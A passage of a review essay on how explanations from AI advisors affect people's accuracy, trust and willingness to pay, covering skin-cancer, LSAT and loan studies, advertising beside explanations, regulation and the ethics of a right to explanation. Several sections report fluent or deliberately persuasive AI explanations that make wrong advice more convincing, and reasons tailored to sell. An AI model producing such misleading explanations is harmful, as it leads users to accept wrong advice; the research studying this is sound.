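The text made lay people more accurate overall because the AI was right five times out of six. With an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time (21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1)), the text would make them less accurate than they were on their own, assuming its effects stayed the same. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, so the AI reduced false alarms more than it helped people find cancers, although a missed cancer is the more serious mistake.

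Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, low-quality texts improved lay people's accuracy more than low-quality heat maps or similar photographs did, which suggests that people were not responding mainly to the quality of the reasons. The texts rarely invented symptoms but often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text pointed out that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A reader could see in the photograph that the mole was uneven and take this as confirmation of the wrong diagnosis.

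The doctors had a harder task because they had to type in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, without a list of options. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI support raised this by about 21 percentage points. Basic support helped them most and the language model's text least, though the difference was not significant. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas non-experts may use the same explanation to form their opinion.

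The doctors' resilience may also reflect how rarely they were right on their own. Wrong advice had few right answers to overturn, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen by the 21 points that lay people lost. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks are not directly comparable, so they also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. More of the students than of the doctors were "deferential", meaning that they got cases right only when the AI did. This supports the idea that expertise protects people, but someone who would have got the difficult cases wrong without any advice also counts as deferential.

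The same weakness affects a finding about lay people. Before seeing the advice, deferential participants were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the others. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That is plausible, but the less skilled participants were also more likely to answer incorrectly on their own in both cases where the AI was wrong.

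Xu and colleagues also varied when the advice appeared. Some participants made a diagnosis before they saw it. Others saw it immediately and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 percentage points on average, but this was not statistically significant. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, with the language model's text. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's university, describes people, including doctors, as more deferential when they saw the advice first. The preprint's results are more mixed, since the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

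### Fluent reasons and confidence numbers

If fluent text makes wrong advice more convincing, a plain number might be safer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with university students in science and technical subjects, who may be more comfortable with numbers and logic puzzles than most non-experts.

In their first experiment, 27 students tried to work out the missing panel in grids of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Average accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, out of 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 to 3.81. The AI's answer made students more accurate, but the explanation raised only their confidence.

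In the second experiment, 100 students each worked on ten such puzzles, and the AI gave those with AI support six right answers and four wrong ones. The experiment measured *error recovery*, which is how often people reject a wrong answer from the AI and choose the right one. Recovering is harder here than rejecting wrong advice about a loan, because each puzzle has eight possible answers. Error recovery was 16.2% for students who read a language model's explanation and 37.5% for those who saw the probability that the AI gave to each possible answer.

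Each group had only 20 students, and the differences across the conditions were not statistically significant (p = .055), so these figures do not establish that numbers protect people better than prose. The revised paper makes no strong claim for probabilities on this task. The comparison was also imperfect because the explanations and the probabilities came from different AI systems. Accuracy was 24.6% in the group without AI support and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the groups with it, which did not differ significantly from one another.

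The third experiment gave a very different result. Eighty students answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which require careful reading and logical argument. The AI was again right about six questions out of ten.

| Support | Followed right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
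| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the language model's explanations followed more right advice and recovered from more wrong advice. Their accuracy was 72.5%, while accepting everything the AI recommended would have given only 60%, so they must have been judging the arguments to some extent. Even so, they corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

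Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the tasks. On the LSAT, both the question and the explanation are in words, so students can compare them directly. In the visual puzzles, they have to translate the words back into shapes. The probabilities were also less informative on the LSAT, where the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The experiments can't separate these reasons, because they used different AI models as well as different tasks.

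A loan advisor's confidence number, such as "Chance of refusal: 84%", would help users notice wrong advice only if it were lower when the advice was wrong.

### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

Many language models now show the steps that lead to an answer, which should give readers a chance to find mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six ways of presenting these steps with 50 people recruited through university classes. The researchers took correct solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 to problems involving arithmetic, facts or logic, and inserted a single mistake into some of them. Participants had to identify the faulty step or report no error.

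These were the results for the three formats that participants liked best:

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Saw a mistake in correct reasoning | Located the inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

Participants were much worse at locating mistakes with the most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, than with plain steps. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating mistakes. It came second to plain steps, but it also led to the most false alarms, and people who see mistakes in sound reasoning may reject good advice.

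The study is too small to rank the formats firmly. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so the false alarm rates could represent as few as two mistaken judgements out of 26 for plain steps and five out of 24 for the series of smaller problems. Lim and colleagues also told participants to look for errors, which a loan website probably wouldn't do. Still, participants were much better at locating mistakes with some formats than with others, which is some reason not to choose a format by popularity alone.

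People may also fail to notice a mistake because they already agree with the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), agreement with the model's answer was the strongest influence on trust, even when the reasoning was flawed. Participants missed the error and still reported high reliance in 27.5% of trials where the reasoning left out a step, compared with 14.5% where it contained a contradiction. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because readers have to know what should have been in the text.

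Explanations can also be designed to mislead. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that younger people, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI highly were most vulnerable to deliberately persuasive explanations of wrong answers.

### Whether people can check the reasons

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer one account of these mixed results. They argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions when it lets them verify the AI's answer, which an explanation of how the AI reached that answer may not do. Mishra and colleagues use this idea to interpret their own results, because their explanations described how the system had assessed a car but gave buyers no further evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people how a model reached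 its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors, apparently because they concentrated on the model instead of the case.

The LSAT result fits this account, since students could compare each step of an argument with the text of the question. The radiology study by Genc and colleagues fits too, since highlighted words helped people understand even the sentences that the AI had misread. Mishra and colleagues also cite evidence that inconsistencies within an explanation make people rely less on wrong answers in particular. A reader can notice that two statements conflict without knowing much about the subject.

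*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* provides weaker support. In one of its experiments, participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more. These are only correlations, and people may have looked at the evidence because they already doubted the AI.

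The skin study is harder to explain this way. Lay people could see the photograph, and the language model's text named features to look for. They could check whether a mole was uneven, but they didn't know whether that degree of unevenness was worrying. The visual puzzles also had all the necessary information on the screen, yet explanations did not improve accuracy. Having the evidence is not enough if people don't know how to interpret it, or if checking it is nearly as hard as solving the problem themselves.

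Whether an explanation can be checked therefore also depends on the reader. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. They knew which features of a mole mattered. Even so, 34 dermatologists improved with the explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

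The best available account is that explanations help when people can check the reasons and mislead when they can't, but these experiments do not test this directly. The law questions differed from the visual puzzles in more than how easy they were to check, and the dermatologists differed from lay people in more than their ability to check. A direct test would give similar people the same explanations of right and wrong advice, but give only some of them a way to check the reasons.

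A loan applicant can check the facts in an explanation but not how much each fact should count. The explanation could therefore help them catch wrong advice caused by an error in their records, but make wrong advice caused by the model itself more convincing.

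## Explanations that win customers

A company that sells an AI advisor can judge its explanations by how many people like them, sign up, keep using the service and pay for it. It can count these without finding out which advice was wrong. These results belong to the consumer objective, but they also matter to users, because good advice can't help someone who refuses to look at it. However, people can like or buy a service for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its advice.

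### What people prefer to read

If a lender asks people what they want from an explanation, they may say that it should be short, precise and complete. Conjoint analysis, a method from market research, makes them trade these qualities off against each other. Participants see pairs of products that differ in several attributes and pick one from each pair. Their choices over many pairs show how much they value each attribute, which is expressed as a number called its part-worth.

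In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) used this method on explanations that varied in format, length and specificity. The format was a counterfactual, a list of factors that had favoured the decision, or a list of factors for and against it. Each explanation contained three or six factors, which were either specific, such as the name of a website the person had visited, or general, such as "sports websites". In the first study, 216 people considered targeted advertisements and refused loans. In the second, 960 people considered a laptop loan or a mortgage that the lender had approved or refused.

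The analysis adds up the part-worths of each explanation to get a total, U, and assumes that:

chance of choosing A over B = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B))

For refused mortgages, explanations with six factors had an average part-worth of 0.283, and those with three had −0.283. If two explanations differ only in the number of factors, a person with average preferences will choose the one with six 64% of the time. Here is the same calculation for the whole second study.

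| Chance of preferring | Laptop loan approved | Mortgage approved | Laptop loan refused | Mortgage refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided list to counterfactual | 86% | 83% | 57% | 49% |
| Six factors to three | 68% | 67% | 52% | 64% |
| Specific factors to general ones | 73% | 72% | 73% | 79% |

The 57%, 49% and 52% did not differ significantly from an even split. People clearly disliked counterfactuals after an approval, when these explanations describe how the lender might have refused. After a refusal, counterfactuals describe how to get approval, and no format was a clear favourite. A lender can therefore tell refused applicants what to change without becoming less popular.

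The participants were choosing for a fictional person, and no real loan was at stake. Ramon and colleagues also did not measure trust or understanding, so the preference for six factors does not mean people would learn more from them.

### Getting people to try medical AI

People are often reluctant to use medical AI even when it performs better than doctors. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, say this is because algorithms seem like black boxes and because people overestimate how well they understand doctors. When participants had to explain how skin scans are checked for cancer, their ratings of their own understanding fell more if a doctor did the checking than if an algorithm did. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* (2024) reports a similar illusion about pharmacists who prepare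 intravenous medicines.

In two of the experiments by Cadario and colleagues, some participants saw a short explanation of how the doctor or algorithm makes a diagnosis. In one, the explanation raised willingness to use the algorithm from 4.61 to 5.31 out of 7, almost the same as for the doctor (5.32). In the other, it raised willingness from 4.66 to 5.49, still 0.58 lower than for the doctor. Willingness to use the doctor did not fall in either experiment.

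They also ran a field test with Google search advertisements for a skin cancer app. One version said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other said it checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. The advertisements appeared 14,013 times and drew 698 clicks. People clicked on the plain version 3.29% of the time and the explanatory version 6.36% of the time.

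A click only opened the app's page in an online store, so the test measured interest rather than use. The extra words also gave readers no way to judge the app's accuracy, which matters because some of these apps perform poorly. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022) describes one that flagged too many moles as suspicious. Dermatologists trusted its risk assessment in only 8.8% of examinations. This may not be the app in the advertisements, but the same sentence about shape, size and colour could be used to advertise either one.

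Explanations can also ease privacy concerns. In four online experiments, Querci, Barbarossa and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining how algorithms work reduces consumers' concerns*, found that detailed explanations of an algorithm made people feel they understood it. This made them less concerned about data collection and therefore more likely to adopt the technology. Some of this reassurance may be reasonable, for instance if people learn that the algorithm needs less data than they feared. But an explanation of how an algorithm works can leave out who else receives the data.

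### Paying for advice about lemonade

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) tested whether explanations affect how people use advice and how much they will pay for it. The researchers had ties to the financial software company Intuit. In the study, 449 online workers ran an imaginary lemonade stand for two weeks, deciding each day how many cups to make. They earned game coins worth two US cents each. From the third day, after players chose a number, an advisor recommended one, and they could switch to it.

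Every group received advice of the same quality, but with a different label. One group read that it came from a human expert. The others read that it came from an algorithm, with either no explanation or one of three short ones. The basic explanation was that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands. A longer one added the player's own sales and market demand, and another added that the algorithm was 90% certain.

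On the first day of advice, 73% of players who saw the certainty figure followed the algorithm, compared with about 57% of those who saw the other labels. Several days of perfect advice then made the labels matter less. On day seven the advisor was designed to fail, and it recommended ten cups when there was no demand. The next day, the share of players following the advice fell by 41% of its previous level in the group with no explanation, compared with 16% in the group that saw the extra factors and 21% in the group that saw the certainty figure.

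At the end, players said how much they would pay to keep the advisor. Those who got no explanation offered 1.005 coins on average, and those who got one offered 1.774, which is 77% more, though the difference is only about one and a half cents.

The explanations that mentioned data were apparently made up. The researchers had set the advice to match the coming demand rather than basing it on records from lemonade stands. Only the 90% figure matched what players experienced. Staying with the advisor after its failure was still the right choice, because its advice became accurate again. If the failure had lasted, the same explanations would have kept players with a bad advisor for longer.

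### Explaining a product before anyone has used it

A more recent experiment suggests that ordinary sales information can have much the same effect as an explanation. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) and consumer products*, Söderlund and Natorina (2026) gave 480 people information about an AI-based safety add-on for cars. The researchers varied whether the text explained how the product worked and whether it described the product's benefits.

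The explanation made the product seem easier to understand, more trustworthy and better at its job. It improved expected performance both directly and by raising trust. Nizette and colleagues similarly found that people who thought an AI service competent and honest were more willing to buy it. But in the car experiment, the description of benefits had similar effects on all three ratings. A list of benefits can tell a buyer what a product is for but little about how it works, so the higher ratings of understanding may partly reflect a good impression of the product.

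Söderlund and Natorina conclude that marketers should provide both kinds of information. They caution that people may respond differently to products where less is at stake. Their participants also had no experience with the add-on, so they could judge its performance only from the text.

### Choosing an advisor whose reasons sound right

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people choose advisors that agree with them. The study used 121 people and everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The researchers first measured each person's values with a questionnaire and worked out which option those values favoured. They then showed the person replies from three AI advisors.

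Suppose someone values caring for others more than achievement, which favours going to the party. The advisors would reply as follows:

| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Matches reasons only | Stay at home | Friendship lasts if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

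The most popular advisor recommended the option that the person's values did not favour, but gave reasons that appealed to those values. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view based on what they care about.

The result may simply reflect the study's design. Two advisors always recommended the same option and split the votes of everyone who liked it, while anyone who preferred the other option had only one advisor to choose. Together, the two advisors whose recommendation matched the decision received 60% of the choices. The questionnaire may also have misidentified which option a person preferred. When two advisors recommended the same option, matching reasons made no significant difference (31% against 29%).

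The preference for the dissenting advisor faded when participants considered using the advisors for new tasks, and no advisor was a clear favourite. The share of people who rejected all three rose with the AI's role, from 12% when they would only consult it to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. People may enjoy an advisor's reasons without wanting to let it decide for them.

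The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study can't show whether anyone chose a better advisor. But it does show how easily reasons can be tailored to a reader's values. The researchers generated arguments for both options from both values, and a company that knew its customers' values could do the same for whatever it wanted to sell.

### Selling space beside the explanation

Companies could also earn money from explanations. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (2023), Greene, Martens and colleagues imagine a platform where advertisers bid to appear next to explanations. A rejected job applicant might read that knowing the programming language Python would have secured an interview, and see an advertisement for a Python course next to that explanation. Few companies offer consumers explanations, partly because doing so earns them no money. The researchers see a benefit in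 advertising because it could pay for more explanations.

But it would also give companies a reason to choose explanations for their advertising value. A job applicant might have got an interview by making any of several changes, such as learning Python or taking an expensive business degree. If business schools pay more for advertisements, the company earns more by recommending the degree. Similarly, our loan applicant could get approved with less debt or more income, and a lender might mention debt because debt consolidation firms pay well.

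Greene and colleagues simulated the effect on revenue. They trained a model on the German Credit Data and scaled up the results for 330 applicants to 75.5 million US credit card applications a year. They assumed that 2.56% of refused applicants would click on an advertisement, at $3.44 a click, and that 0.52% of approved applicants would do so, at $0.86 a click. On average, a refusal would then earn about 8.8 cents and an approval less than half a cent. They also assumed that advertisers would pay ten times as much for four factors, including housing and employment.

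| What the lender does | Simulated revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | $4.5 million |
| Favours explanations with valuable factors | $9.4 million |
| Adds an unnecessary valuable factor | $11.2 million |
| Refuses more applicants | $14.7 million |
| Adds the factor and refuses more applicants | $45.1 million |

The tenfold rise depends heavily on the assumed prices, and the simulation leaves out the interest a lender would lose by refusing good borrowers. Even the highest figure is only about 60 cents per application, and few lenders would refuse a good borrower for that amount.

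Padding is a more realistic danger because it takes almost no effort. A lender could tell our applicant, "With £4,000 less debt and £2,000 more income, you could expect approval." This is true, but the smaller debt alone would be enough. Customers might not object, since Ramon and colleagues found that people generally preferred six factors to three.

### Could compulsory explanations harm consumers?

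If companies choose explanations for profit, a regulator might make them explain everything. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, use an economic model to argue that this can backfire. Two firms sell an AI-based product, such as a loan. Apart from a fixed amount that is the same for both firms, a customer's benefit from buying is:

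θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is what the customer loses from an unsatisfactory explanation. It depends on d, the distance between the explanation that would suit the customer and the one offered, and on t, how much a poor fit matters. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). At full explanation the last term disappears, so every customer is equally happy with either firm's explanation. The firms then have one less way to stand out and must compete harder on price.

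Suppose there are 1,000 customers, t is £100, and two firms use very different methods of explanation and each spend £1,000 on quality. In the model, two equally good firms of this kind split the customers and charge t(1 − ξ).

| Level of explanation | Price | Each firm's revenue | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | £10 | £5,000 | £4,000 |
| 0.96 | £4 | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| 0.99 | £1 | £500 | −£500 |

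Without regulation, these firms would choose 0.96, although explaining more costs them nothing. Up to a point, customers gain from a stricter rule because they get better explanations and lower prices. But if the regulator demands 0.99, both firms lose money and leave the market, and customers have nothing to buy.

The title makes the result sound more general than it is. In the model, compulsory explanation usually makes society better off if the regulator chooses the right level, although it is sometimes no better than a voluntary standard. The harm comes from demanding too much explanation. When the firms use the same method of explanation, doing so leaves the model with no stable outcome, so it can't predict what the firms would do, and it doesn't show that consumers would suffer.

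Several assumptions also fit loan advice badly:

- **There are only two firms.** In a larger market, customers could go elsewhere if one firm left.
- **Everyone buys.** Refused applicants, who have most need of an explanation, do not appear in the model.
- **Explanations are free.** The software often is, but Greene and colleagues point out that companies also face technical costs and the risk that applicants will challenge their decisions. Such costs would strengthen the case against a strict rule.
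- **Quality does not depend on explanation.** If explaining a model helps a firm find its faults, as in Ferrario and Loi's dermatology example, a rule could improve the product.
- **More explanation never makes a customer worse off.** The experiments on wrong skin diagnoses contradict this, since a fluent explanation could make people less accurate.

The last assumption matters most here because it makes more explanation better for the customer by definition, so the model cannot represent a firm that uses explanations to mislead. The model is useful as a warning that a rule can affect prices and competition, but it is little help in judging whether a particular rule would protect applicants.

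### Good service or persuasion?

Explanations that win customers are easiest to justify when people are rejecting something that would help them. Cadario and colleagues argue that medical AI is cheap, easy to expand and often more accurate than doctors, so people lose out when they are reluctant to use it. Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, note that such apps are useful only if people trust the advice and intend to follow it. The managers in the bread-shop experiment would have earned more if they had followed the algorithm more often. Giving no explanation is not neutral either, if people already favour doctors because they wrongly think they understand how doctors decide.

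Critics reply that choosing an explanation because it increases acceptance is a form of persuasion. Greene and colleagues warn that companies could use what they know about people's biases to design explanations that create unwarranted trust. They compare this to the tricks fraudsters use to obtain sensitive data. Ben David and colleagues come close to accepting what worries these critics. They write that truthfulness sometimes matters above all else, but that at other times it makes sense to sacrifice it for the system's goal. If that goal is a sale, a less truthful explanation may harm the user.

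Both sides can accept that more people should use a good service. They disagree about whether a company may attract users with an explanation that gives no evidence that the service is good. As in the earlier example of 100 loan applicants, the same rise in acceptance helps people if the advisor is accurate and harms them if it is not. So someone has to establish that the service is good before counting its popularity as a benefit to users, and the company selling it is not the best judge.

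Ferrario and Loi's idea of warranted trust helps tell the two cases apart, because it requires that a worse system would have inspired less trust. Most of the explanations in these experiments fail this test. A bad skin cancer app could truthfully say that it compares the shape, size and colour of moles, and a bad lemonade advisor could cite years of data. An honest accuracy figure passes, because a worse advisor would have to report a lower one. It was also the explanation that persuaded most players to take the lemonade advice on the first day, so a company with a good product may be able to inform its customers and still win them. A company with a bad product has to choose between the two, and its customers have the most to lose if it doesn't inform them.

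## What is owed to a person affected by an AI decision

A lender may owe people an honest explanation of its decisions even when it has no commercial reason to give one, for example because it would lose customers. The ethical objective of an explanation is to respect people's rights and let them contest decisions, and this applies even to people the lender has no interest in pleasing.

Suppose our applicant ignores the advisor's warning and applies. The lender scores the application with the same model, gets 52 points and refuses. The applicant no longer has to decide whether to follow advice, but is now affected by the lender's decision. What must the lender tell them?

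### Planning ahead and putting mistakes right

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. He cannot show that he is innocent, and he could not have avoided arrest by following the rules because he didn't know them. The paper's real example is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used its scores when deciding whom to dismiss, and teachers could find nobody to explain them.

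Josef K. and the teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them under an institution's rules. People need some say in the rules, the ability to plan how to meet them, and a way to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends partly on accountability, because spending two years paying off debts to qualify for a loan makes little sense if a clerical error could still get you rejected and you couldn't correct it.

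For Vredenburgh, a right is a limit on what decision-makers may do. It has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives without being too burdensome. The interest in self-advocacy is strong enough to justify a right only where some people have authority over others who can't reasonably opt out. Lending arguably qualifies, since many people can't buy a home without a loan.

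Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness is no substitute for an explanation, using the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have complained, because they would not have known that the score mattered. They would have needed the employer's reasons for thinking the test relevant to the job.

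Vredenburgh argues for two kinds of explanation. A *normative* explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can dispute the rule or its use. A *causal* explanation gives the rule and general facts about what helps people satisfy it, so that they can plan. In lending, these facts would concern what makes borrowers more likely to repay. A counterfactual explanation cannot replace these facts, because it describes only the model, which may be wrong about who repays.

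The main objection is cost. Simple explanations may leave out what people need, detailed ones may be usable only by experts, and tailoring an explanation to every applicant would be expensive. In response, Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules, along with free expert help in using it.

A one-sentence description of how a system works can be enough for the people it affects to spot a mistake. An Australian welfare system looked for overpaid benefits by averaging each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the system would assume they earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It could then wrongly demand repayment of benefits they claimed when they had no income. Anyone with seasonal work could spot this mistake if told that the system averaged their income.

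In that case, the rule was at fault. But our applicant's own file could contain an error that a general description would not reveal, so they also need to see the data the lender used about them.

### Explanation as a check on power

Vredenburgh focuses on the person who receives the decision. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful also owe explanations to the wider political community. Lazar defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. AI can concentrate this power. For example, courts in many parts of the United States have used COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The head of the company that makes it could affect bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

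In Lazar's view, good results are not normally enough to justify such power. Those who hold it must also use it in the right way, by staying within set limits, applying known rules consistently and letting people challenge decisions. Lazar calls this procedural legitimacy. They must also have the right to use it. Lazar calls this proper authority and thinks it usually comes from the community's authorisation.

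Lazar then argues that neither standard can be met in secret. If a state treated everyone correctly but made it impossible for citizens to find this out, they could not hold it to account when it stopped. They would also lack equal standing because, in Lazar's view, people who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals. So reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that power is legitimate and authorised. If the powerful use AI to make decisions, they have to explain the AI too.

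The argument fits governments and courts better than a small lender. Lazar allows that some decisions, such as whom to befriend, are ours alone to make, and a lender might say the same about its own money. That reply is much weaker if most lenders buy their scores from one company, which could then shut a person out of borrowing.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk is also concerned with power, mainly that of governments, and argues that counterfactual explanations can increase it. These explanations help people get what they want, but recipients have to accept them on authority, without learning the reasons for the decision or why the system offered one change rather than another. If the outcome matters enough, they have little choice but to comply. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as moving house or getting mental health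 treatment. Giving the parents this way to keep their child would also give the state control over their private lives.

Counterfactuals also make the refusal look like the applicant's problem to fix. Our applicant learns to cut their debts by £4,000, but not whether the lender ought to penalise debt so heavily. Pamuk prefers *system-level justifications*, which explain to the public how a system distributes benefits and burdens and defend this by standards that citizens have settled politically. These would help people challenge the system together. However, they would not show our applicant how to get a loan next year, so they seem better as an addition to counterfactuals than as a replacement.

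### A justification or an account of the mechanism

Some philosophers go further and hold that people are owed only a justification, meaning the reasons that make a decision correct, whether or not the model used them. Models often work with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what matters. Our applicant might learn from a perfectly accurate account of the mechanism that time in the job added 3 points, but not whether the refusal was right. A justification would be that someone with this income, these debts and two missed payments would probably struggle with another monthly bill. The applicant could answer that by showing one of the debts ends next month.

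The weakness of this view is that a lender can write a justification for a decision it made on other grounds. Suppose the lender's model had marked the applicant down for their postcode. A language model could still produce a convincing paragraph about debts. The applicant would argue about debts while the postcode kept counting against them and their neighbours. To contest a decision properly, people need to know which factors the lender actually used and why it considers them good reasons.

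Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, doubts that current after-the-fact methods, such as LIME and SHAP, can tell loan applicants what the lender based its decision on. Robbins first sets aside outputs that people can check independently. If an AI classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is, so an explanation adds nothing of ethical value. A loan refusal is harder to check, partly because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. An explanation seems more useful in this case, since it might reveal that the model had relied on race.

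Robbins replies that a lender would probably not give the model race as an input. The model might instead use a combination of address, name and other details that stands in for race, and people would not recognise it in a list of features. They also could not check whether the list accurately described the model. Robbins compares producing these explanations to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to any of its members. Robbins concludes that the explanations have no ethical value, and that organisations should avoid opaque models where people need to understand the decision.

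This is a good argument against treating a feature list as proof that a decision was fair, but it does not show that such lists are ethically worthless. Even if the estimated weights are poor, an applicant can use the list to spot a false entry in their records, which gives them grounds for a challenge. The argument does not apply to our toy lender, because its model is simple enough to publish.

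Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, distinguish several things such a right might mean, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. They argue that in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. One could accept this and still think that a lender should explain its refusals, since something can be good to do even if no one has a right to it.

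Applied to the refused loan, the positions call for quite different information.

| Position | What the lender would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The scoring rules in outline, the reasons for them, and what tends to make borrowers repay |
| Lazar | Enough for competent members of the public to check that the lender uses its power properly and has a right to it |
| Pamuk | A public defence of whom the scoring system helps and harms |
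| Justification only | Reasons why refusing this applicant was correct |
| Robbins | A model that people can read, where they need to understand the decision |
| Karlan and Kugelberg | In most cases, nothing that the applicant can claim as a right |

### What doctors tell their patients

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for longer. *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, by Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, compares AI explanations with informed consent, in which a doctor explains a treatment and the patient accepts or refuses it. Under American Medical Association guidance, doctors should describe the risks, benefits and alternatives in language a middle-school pupil could follow, and invite questions.

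Doctors had long accepted a duty to be truthful, but until the middle of the twentieth century they did not always describe the risks or offer a choice. US courts began to establish the patient's right to decide in 1905, and in a 1957 case they added that patients should understand what they are told. Social movements, including feminist self-help groups, pressed doctors to share decisions.

Menon and colleagues conclude from this history that explaining a decision to someone recognises their dignity, so it can have value even if it changes nothing else. They add that the explanation doesn't have to be exhaustive, and the amount of detail can depend on the risk. They also warn that companies may respond to any rule by doing the bare minimum, and advise policymakers to ask for evidence. A signed consent form does not prove that the patient understood it, and the same is true of a box that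 an applicant ticks on a loan website.

The comparison has limits. A patient hears the explanation before treatment and can refuse to go ahead, whereas our applicant hears it after the decision. A doctor also has a professional duty to act in the patient's interests, and a lender generally has no such duty to the applicant.

An explanation can fail to tell a patient what they want to know. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) imagine a patient who asks why an ultrasound scan requires a contrast agent. A technical answer would be that the agent reflects sound waves and makes blood flow visible, but the patient may want to know whether the doctor suspects cancer and whether the agent has side effects. With AI advice, patients could reasonably ask how good the system is, where it gets its information, whether it is racially biased and whether its developer has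 a conflict of interest. Current explanation methods mostly show which inputs affect the model's output, which answers few of these questions.

Ploug and Holm add that some requests for an explanation are better understood as challenges. A patient who says "I thought it was much more likely to be Y" is disputing the diagnosis. When our applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", they may mean "I think you have made a mistake." A list of points answers the question as worded, but someone at the lender has to look at the case again to respond to the challenge.

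### When explanations lead to fewer appeals

A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found that explanations made people less likely to appeal an AI-assisted decision, although one might expect more appeals if explanations help people contest decisions. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026) describes how 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third received no explanation.

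All the ratings were on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell:

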